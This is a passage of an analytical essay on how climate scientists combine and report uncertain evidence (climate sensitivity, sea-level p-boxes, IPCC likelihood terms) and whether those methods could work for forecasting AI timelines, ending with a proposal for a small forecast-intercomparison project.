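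Forster and colleagues combined the four lines of evidence by judgment rather than a new Bayesian calculation, and rounded to the nearest half degree. They chose 2°C as the lower very likely bound because several lines supported it. Emergent constraints gave an upper bound of 5°C. When they left that line out and used Sherwood and colleagues' work, they again got a value close to 5°C. They put each end of the likely range about halfway between the best estimate of 3°C and the corresponding very likely bound, which gives 2.5 and 4°C.

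This was a cautious way to combine the evidence. Feedback physics alone gave a lower bound of 2.1°C, above the combined bound of 2.0°C, and Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation had put the 5th percentile at 2.3°C. The two assessments aren't independent, though, because Forster and Kyle Armour, both lead authors of the chapter, also co-wrote Sherwood's paper.

### Models that ran too hot

The table has no row for the climate models' own sensitivities, which were the IPCC's main evidence up to its third report, in 2001. By 2021 these sensitivities had become harder to use because some of the newest models had values above 5°C and the spread between models had grown, despite decades of improvements.

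Some of the high values arose because modellers had corrected errors in how they simulated clouds that contain both ice and liquid water, which made some models more sensitive. But these models tended to simulate more warming since 1975 than had occurred. The few that researchers had tested on past climates also fell outside the observed ranges.

Forster and colleagues left out the models' own values mainly to avoid double counting. Models had already contributed to all four lines of evidence. For example, they helped convert local ice-age temperatures into a global average. The IPCC then used the assessed range to constrain its projections of global temperature. It ran emulators, which are simple models that reproduce the behaviour of complex ones, and adjusted them to match the sensitivity in the bottom row of the table. The hot models remained useful as examples of what an unlikely but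 very damaging climate might look like.

### Common experiments

Because modelling groups run the same experiments, researchers could see that some models warmed too much. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) sets these experiments and collects the results. In one, every group suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model and leaves it there. In others, the groups simulate the period since 1850 or a shared set of future emissions scenarios. If two models warm by different amounts in the same experiment, the difference comes from the models or from chance fluctuations in the weather they simulate.

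This also lets researchers trace a disagreement to its source. About 70% of the differences in climate sensitivity between models come from clouds. In one study, replacing a model's atmosphere component with another version changed its sensitivity by 1.4°C, while replacing the ocean component changed it by less than 0.05°C.

Comparisons between climate models are weaker when the groups running them don't use the same settings. In simulations of the last ice age, all the groups in the IPCC's comparison set carbon dioxide at 190 parts per million. For a much warmer period about 50 million years ago, the real concentration is less certain, and different groups used 840, 1,120 or 1,680 parts per million. Differences between those simulations come partly from the models and partly from the carbon dioxide levels.

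In 2009, Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton used common experiments to divide the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts:

total variance = natural variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

They fitted a smooth curve to each model's temperatures under each of three emissions scenarios. They then estimated natural variability from the fluctuations around the curves, model uncertainty from the differences between models under the same scenario, and scenario uncertainty from the differences between the scenarios' average curves.

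The largest source of uncertainty depends on how far ahead we look. For global temperature, natural variability matters a lot in the first decade, differences between models matter most for the next few decades, and emissions matter most by late in the century. For a single region, natural variability remains important for longer. Better climate models can reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between models, but they can't be used to predict what governments will do about emissions.

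The split is partly arbitrary because the scenarios have no probabilities. Adding a scenario with extreme emissions would increase the third part even if nobody thought such emissions likely. The second part is only the spread among the models that somebody happened to build, which could be smaller or larger than scientists' real uncertainty.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC describes its uncertainty on two scales. The likelihood scale expresses probabilities and, besides "likely" and "very likely", includes "extremely likely" for at least 95% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and describes how good the evidence is and how consistent it is.

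A statement can include both a likelihood and a confidence level. In a correction to its 2021 report, the IPCC says that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2°C (high confidence) and 5°C (medium confidence). Both ends belong to the same 90% range, but the evidence for the upper end is weaker, so new research is more likely to change it.

Readers don't always interpret these terms as the scientists intended. For its 2013 sea-level projections, the IPCC took a range that covered 90% of the model results and called it "likely", meaning a probability of about 66%, to allow for errors that the models might share. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) examined five regional assessments that had relied on those figures without help from an IPCC author. Four treated the range as 90% probable and one as at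 least 66%. None used the intended meaning, so all five missed the allowance for shared errors.

### Sea level

Forster and colleagues could combine their four lines of evidence because they broadly agreed. Projections of sea-level rise differ much more between methods, mainly in what they show for the ice sheets. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. If the shelves broke up, the ice behind them could flow into the sea much faster. Some researchers think the breakup would also leave cliffs so tall that they would collapse under their own weight, a process called marine ice-cliff instability. Others doubt that this would happen on a large scale.

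In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC produced four probability distributions of sea-level rise, which differed in how they treated the ice sheets. Two came from comparison projects that each combined several ice-sheet models. A third used a single Antarctic model that includes ice-cliff collapse. The fourth used structured expert judgment, in which organisers ask specialists for probabilities and combine the answers by a fixed rule. Unlike an ordinary survey, this method may give more weight to people who did well on test questions with known answers. Experts can allow for processes that the models leave out, although they may have little more than intuition to guide them.

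The IPCC put the first two distributions into a medium-confidence projection. It added the other two only in a separate, low-confidence projection, because there was little evidence for ice-cliff collapse and researchers disagreed about it. For each projection, it combined the distributions in a probability box, or p-box, which shows the outer limits of them all.

Two hypothetical methods show how a p-box differs from an average. Method A gives a bell curve centred on a sea-level rise of 0.7 metres by 2100, with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. Method B gives one centred on 1.1 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres.

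| | Method A | Method B | Equal average | P-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th percentile | 0.56 m | 0.72 m | Between the two | 0.56–0.72 m |
| 83rd percentile | 0.84 m | 1.48 m | Between the two | 0.84–1.48 m |
| Chance of more than 1.5 m | Almost 0% | 16% | 8% | 0–16% |

The p-box's likely range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile, or 0.56 to 1.48 metres. Method A gives this range an 83% probability and Method B gives it 74%, so supporters of either method can accept that it is at least 66% probable. The average of the two methods gives an 8% chance of more than 1.5 metres, a figure neither method produces. That chance would fall to 1.6% if Method A had nine times the weight of Method B, and there may be no good reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

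The IPCC's two projections differ most when emissions are very high. *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* projects, with low confidence, a rise of up to 1.6 metres by 2100 at the 83rd percentile and 2.3 metres at the 95th. A 2019 special report put the top of its likely range at 1.1 metres for a similar scenario. With low emissions, ice-sheet instabilities seem to add relatively little to sea level.

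The IPCC also turned the projections into dates. One chart shows when the sea will have risen by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, with a separate result for each of four ways of treating the ice sheets. Planners can see how much the date depends on the method, which a single combined date would not show.

### Do shared models and shared data weaken the agreement?

Agreement between climate models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that modelling groups often share code, and sometimes whole components, so the models are better seen as families than as independent attempts. Even Charney's five simulations came from only two laboratories. Groups may also adjust or abandon a model that gives strange results before publishing it, which could make the published models agree more closely than the science justifies.

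The final range leaves out the models' sensitivities partly because of this problem, but that doesn't solve it completely. Models still contribute to each line of evidence, and many emergent constraints use the same models. Some of these constraints also rely on the same ice-age temperatures as the evidence from past climates. Forster and colleagues therefore did not treat the emergent constraints as independent of one another, and widened the range for that line of evidence. They argue that the result doesn't depend on any one of the four lines, which the check without emergent constraints supports. They also argue that all four are unlikely to have the same bias. This is a judgment, but a reasonable one, since a thermometer record and an ice core have few sources of error in common.

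Giving every model equal weight is also open to objection, because a laboratory that submits three versions of its model gets three times the influence. But unequal weights have to be justified too. Forster and colleagues think researchers should test each model against observations rather than discount it just because its sensitivity is high or low. Even then, a model with too high a sensitivity can reproduce the warming since 1850 if it also exaggerates the cooling from air pollution, so Forster and colleagues also looked at the period after 1975, when that exaggeration matters less.

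Sometimes the choice of weights makes little difference. Forster and colleagues got 3.4°C when they averaged studies of past climates within two groups of periods and then averaged the groups, and 3.3°C when they averaged all the studies that considered several sources of uncertainty. Weights would matter a great deal for sea level, but the p-box doesn't use any. Researchers must still decide which studies to include, and a single extreme study can set the outer edge of the p-box.

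### What happens to the tails

Critics have also worried that a report many scientists must agree on will leave out the worst cases. The IPCC's sea-level projections give them some support. Its first three reports left rapid ice-sheet changes out of their projection tables and described a large contribution from Antarctica this century as unlikely. By 2007, new observations had shown changes that existing ice-sheet models couldn't explain. The IPCC then declined to give a best estimate or a likely range. It published an illustrative figure of up to 0.17 metres for faster ice flow but didn't add it to the totals.

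Some observers called this courageous. Others thought that including only some ice-sheet processes would confuse people, and users who looked only at the table could easily have planned for too small a rise. The 2013 report restored a likely range and added a written warning that a collapse in Antarctica could raise the sea by several tenths of a metre more. Four of the five regional assessments that Kopp and colleagues examined tried to allow for such a collapse, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as its reason.

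The IPCC showed the low-confidence projection in its main 2021 figures in response to this experience. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the IPCC's sea-level chapter, argue that this will help planners weigh both kinds of uncertainty. They also point out that the IPCC made low-confidence projections only for low and very high emissions, which leaves a large gap in between, where current policies lead. Researchers had not studied the ice sheets well enough to say at what level of emissions the instabilities would become important.

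A p-box is also awkward for anyone who needs a single probability. To decide whether a higher sea wall is worth its cost, an engineer would normally multiply the damage from each possible sea level by its probability. The engineer can't do this if the probability is only known to be between 0 and 16%. *Fusion of probabilistic projections of sea-level rise* instead combines the ice-sheet models and the expert judgments into one distribution. For low emissions, it gives a 90% range of 0.3 to 1.0 metres by 2100. A single distribution is easier to use, but it brings back the choice of how much to trust each method.

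Planners can also choose which part of the distribution to use based on the decision they face. In its 2018 guidance, California recommended the 83rd percentile for projects where flooding would do little harm, and an extreme scenario, based on a global sea-level rise of 2.5 metres by 2100, for projects where it would do the most. The state could decide which projects should be able to survive the extreme scenario without knowing how probable it was.

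## Whether the climate approach would work for AI timelines

AI forecasters could copy many of the methods climate scientists use to compare models and report disagreement. The calculation that narrowed the range of estimates for climate sensitivity would be harder to copy, because it requires separate bodies of evidence about one quantity, and most AI forecasts rely on the same few years of progress.

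### Seven things climate scientists rely on

Climate sensitivity is a useful target partly because it doesn't depend on emissions policy. AI forecasters have no agreed target. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related milestones, including AI that does original science as well as an expert and AI that matches an educated adult in ten cognitive domains. Forecasters could agree on a target at any time, and it need not be a date. They might do better to combine evidence about something that determines the date, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, and calculate dates from that. The AI Futures Project already combines evidence this way on a small scale when it uses three methods to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

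The lack of an equivalent to known physics is a bigger problem, because forecasters can't fix it by agreement. A climate modeller who doubts one feedback still knows that warming stops only when the planet loses as much heat as it gains. AI researchers have scaling laws, but these are observed regularities, and they predict a model's loss better than its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, gives the example of adding large numbers. Models improved at this sharply once people told them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew.

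AI forecasting has some independent lines of evidence, but fewer than it seems. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But these methods seem less independent than that implies, because so much of their evidence overlaps. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. World output since 10,000 BCE and Davidson's count of failed years have little in common with METR's coding tasks, but these more separate sources are also the least informative about the next ten years.

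Climate modellers can start a model in 1850, or run it under ice-age conditions, and compare the result with what happened. AI forecasters can make such comparisons only for intermediate steps towards transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues describe one such check by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters did not. These checks also depend on which questions the organisers think are worth asking. Epoch AI scored a survey of 2025 forecasts that it describes as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", with about half of the questions on benchmarks related to AI research.

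AI forecasters don't yet run common experiments, although these would be the easiest feature of the climate approach to adopt, because even forecasters who strongly disagree can run their models on the same inputs. According to Sarma and colleagues, independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the most influential models or look for errors in their code.

Most of the scenarios that AI forecasters have are unsuited to the climate approach because they describe outcomes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed four for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. An emissions scenario describes what people do, and the climate model calculates the outcome. An equivalent for AI would fix the amount companies spend on chips, or impose a limit on training runs, and forecasters would then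 estimate the date. Lifland and colleagues partly do this by estimating dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

AI forecasting most clearly lacks time for review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released in February, covers evidence published before December 2025. It projected that AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027, at 80% success, if the seven-month doubling time continued. METR published a figure above three hours in May 2026. The report also quoted experts' median forecasts for FrontierMath of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By Todd's count, the best score was 94% in September.

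### Multiplying, averaging and bounding

Suppose method A gives 2028 for some milestone, with a standard deviation of two years, and method B gives 2050, with a standard deviation of ten. Both distributions are normal curves. (These put some probability on dates that have already passed, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

If A and B are independent evidence, we can multiply the curves. Each date then counts in proportion to one over its variance:

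combined date = (2028 ÷ 2² + 2050 ÷ 10²) ÷ (1 ÷ 2² + 1 ÷ 10²) ≈ 2029

The combined standard deviation is still about two years. Method A has 25 times the weight of method B, so B hardly matters.

An equal linear pool instead averages the two curves, which gives a mean of 2039. Its variance is the average of the two variances (52) plus the squared distance of each mean from 2039 (121), for a total of 173. Its standard deviation is therefore about 13 years.

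| Chance by | Method A | Method B | Multiplied | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 84% | 2% | 72% | 43% |
| 2035 | Almost 100% | 7% | Almost 100% | 53% |
| 2040 | Almost 100% | 16% | Almost 100% | 58% |
| 2050 | Almost 100% | 50% | Almost 100% | 75% |

Multiplying is valid if both methods forecast the same event, their errors are unrelated, and their standard deviations are accurate. That is doubtful in this example, because if all three conditions held, the methods would disagree by 22 years or more only about 3% of the time. It is more likely that one of the standard deviations is too small or that the methods are forecasting different things. If A's standard deviation should be ten years, like B's, multiplying gives 2039 with a standard deviation of seven years. The 2029 result therefore depends almost entirely on A's stated standard deviation of a couple of years.

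There is some evidence that such claims are too confident. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) applied a correction inspired by quantitative finance to five AGI forecasts and got a wider interval than the forecaster had reported every time. But a prediction Saks registered in advance failed, so I wouldn't use the correction to decide how much wider the intervals should be.

Correlated errors can also make the combined date earlier than either method's own date. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula puts it in mid-2026, because B's late date then implies that A's date is slightly too late as well. This result is correct if the standard deviations and the correlation are right, but nobody knows them well enough to trust it.

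Averaging is legitimate when A and B are rival models and only one can be right. Each model's weight is then the probability that it is the right one. Adding another rival doesn't narrow the pooled distribution, and it shouldn't. But the mean of the pool can be a poor summary. In this example the mean is 2039 and the median is about 2032, yet the pool gives only a 4% chance to the four years around 2039, because the milestone is unlikely to arrive then under either model.

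A third rule, which Samotsvety's forecasters use according to Sarma and colleagues, is to drop the most extreme answers and take the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Applied to A and B without dropping either, it gives a 95% chance by 2035, because one method's probability is close to 100% while the other's is only moderately low. The rule makes more sense for a team whose members have discussed the same evidence than for two methods that contradict each other.

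Most pairs of AI forecasting methods fall somewhere between separate evidence and rival models. A forecaster could reasonably multiply Davidson's base rate by the evidence from current capabilities, since he left that evidence out on purpose. Multiplying a survey by METR's trend would count the trend twice, because the respondents have seen it.

When nobody can justify the weights, it may be better to report the bounds and leave out the average. The bounds for 2035 are 7% and almost 100%, which gives little guidance but accurately describes the disagreement. The bounds are more helpful for 2050, when even method B gives a 50% chance. A government deciding whether to prepare by mid-century can use that without choosing a method. Readers who trust one method more can apply their own weights to the two curves, which they couldn't do with only the average of 2039.

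### The weights forecasters already use

Several forecasters have already weighted methods or hypotheses, though their weights don't all mean the same thing. Cotra weighted anchors within one model, Epoch AI's staff weighted whole models, and each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters weighted three ways to estimate the compute an Automated Coder needs. Of these forecasters, only Davidson used a rule to change the weights.

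Lifland and colleagues prefer coding uplift to time horizons because they are much less uncertain about the uplift an Automated Coder would need, and because their result then depends less on whether the trend accelerates. These are good reasons, but they concern one input to one model. Someone who distrusts the rest of the model can't express that by changing the three weights.

The weights hardly mattered in August, because the AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates, but they would matter a great deal for A and B. If two people disagreed about A as much as Epoch AI's staff disagreed about biological anchors, one would give A a weight of 0.83 and the other 0.14, and their pooled chances by 2035 would be 84% and 20%.

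Forecasters' track records might eventually provide better weights. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2011 to 2015 tournament, funded by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, in which organisers could identify forecasters who did substantially better than the rest. Giving those people more weight improves short-range forecasts, but nobody has shown how to do the same for events decades away.

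### Who could run an assessment

RAND has the most detailed proposals. Sarma and colleagues call for a wider range of methods, with help from econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. They also want adversarial validation, in which outsiders look for flaws in the leading models. Independent teams would rebuild the biological-anchors model and vary its parameters, others would build competing models, and "red teams" would look for conditions under which the forecasts fail. A public record would list the assumptions in each model.

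That record seems to be the closest published proposal to a model intercomparison for AI timelines. It would show where two models differ, but finding out which difference changes the estimated arrival date would require running both on the same inputs. These are still recommendations, and Sarma and colleagues wrote their research agenda as a request for proposals to government agencies, philanthropists, universities and AI companies.

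The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is further along as an institution, since it is in its second edition and has advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its section on capabilities by 2030 gives no date for AGI. It presents the OECD's four scenarios as plausible, without assigning probabilities, and pairs each with a precedent. For example, airliners stopped getting faster after about 1960, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. The section also covers a pilot study on whether six years of AI progress might soon fit into two. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%, and the report gives both figures without averaging them.

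The four scenarios show disagreement honestly, but they are hard to learn from. They range from stagnation to AI that matches people at cognitive work, so almost any outcome by 2030 will fit one of them.

The United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, with a mandate to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) sorts future developments into the short, medium and long term without saying how many years each lasts. It puts self-improving AI agents in the long term, but readers can't tell whether this contradicts the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 for AI that makes human researchers unnecessary.

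The panel does better with economic forecasts. It lists estimates ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to an about tenfold rise in output in a scenario of full automation, and it attributes much of the difference to assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. It could treat timelines the same way. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, with shorter briefs on particular subjects as they arise. The preliminary report lists several possible subjects, including child safety and the environment, but not timelines.

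### The case against

A committee may be too slow. Between August and November, Lifland's forecasts moved more than two years earlier. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year. If committee members have to agree on a date, they will probably publish one that is already outdated or too vague to be proved wrong.

An official date could also do harm by looking more certain than it is. People already repeat medians without the rest of the distribution, and the UN's name on a median would make this worse. Careful wording may not help, because many regional planners misread the IPCC's "likely" ranges for sea level.

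AI forecasts can also affect what they forecast. The pace of AI development depends on investors, engineers and governments who read forecasts, whereas the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide doesn't depend on what anyone publishes about it. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, and Sarma and colleagues describe how it became a shared plan because every company expected its competitors to keep to the curve. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon might attract money and hasten its arrival, or alarm governments and delay it. Forecasters can avoid some of this feedback by assuming a fixed path of spending, as climate modellers do with emissions.

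Some forecasters also campaign for particular policies. Lifland and colleagues published their second-quarter update in mid-August partly because they had been finishing a policy plan and a post on how to regulate American AI companies. Sceptics will wonder whether their dates are biased, though the policy work doesn't prove that they are. The UN panel has an advantage here because its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

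AI companies hold the best evidence about how much AI speeds up research and have a financial interest in what people conclude from it. Sarma and colleagues give two examples from benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its results for o3. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking but released a substantially different one. Anyone writing an assessment based on company data would need to report who supplied each number and what they withheld. METR's report on Anthropic shows that this is possible, but also that outsiders may be unable to check the main conclusion.

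Sarma and colleagues also concede that most of the work they recommend will come too late to matter if the shortest timelines are right. They would do it anyway, because building something that turns out to be unnecessary is much better than needing it and not having it. That argument is convincing for a small project that could start next quarter, but much less so for a new international body.

### The least that could work

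A small project could begin with three fixed targets: the Automated Coder, AGI by LEAP's definition, and a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. These cover capability, a product on sale and social change. If a definition proved flawed, the organisers would add a new target and keep the old one so that forecasts remained comparable over time. Every team would give two sets of probabilities for the same years, such as 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100. One set would assume that spending on computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, and the other that it stays at today's level.

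Each quarter, the organisers would publish a fixed set of data like the one for a many-analyst study, with pretraining loss added. Every method would need at least three teams from different institutions. There may not be enough forecasters for all five methods at first, so the organisers should start with trend extrapolation, compute models and expert panels, whose dates change most often. A base rate needs updating only about once a year.

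The teams would also run common experiments. They could rerun their models on data from before 2023 and "predict" 2026. Everyone knows what happened, so a good result would prove little, but a bad one would be strong evidence against the model. Another experiment could copy the one in which climate modellers suddenly quadruple carbon dioxide. Each team would assume that the quantity its method extrapolates grows half as fast from early 2026. For compute, this means half as many orders of magnitude a year. The table applies this slowdown to three calculations from earlier sections.

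| Calculation | Original date | Date with half the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon reaches a work-year, with 4.3-month doublings | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| Effective compute closes Cotra's gap, at Epoch AI's growth rate | About 2032 | About 2037 |
| Davidson's calendar-year formula, with a first-year probability of 1/300 | 2395 | 2395 |

The three forecasts have different targets, so only the shifts in their dates are worth comparing. The same slowdown delays one date by two and a half years and another by more than five, and leaves Davidson's unchanged because calendar years pass at the same rate whatever happens in AI. A policymaker could learn more about what a slowdown would achieve from these shifts than from the three original dates.

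The quarterly publication would show every team's curve, grouped by method, with the outer bounds and a short explanation of how much confidence each method deserves. An appendix would give a weighted average, with the weights stated, for anyone who needed a single distribution. Sarma and colleagues think that very short timelines would call for something closer to quantitative finance, with many indicators updated continuously, so the teams should also be able to publish between quarters. METR's November report would have justified an extra update. Either of the developments that Sarma and colleagues suggest as reasons to reassess long timelines would also justify one: AI that completes software projects of several weeks unaided, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

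The UN panel or the *International AI Safety Report* could review the forecasting methods once a year. Contributors would have to agree on whether a method was sound and how much confidence it deserved, but not on an arrival date.
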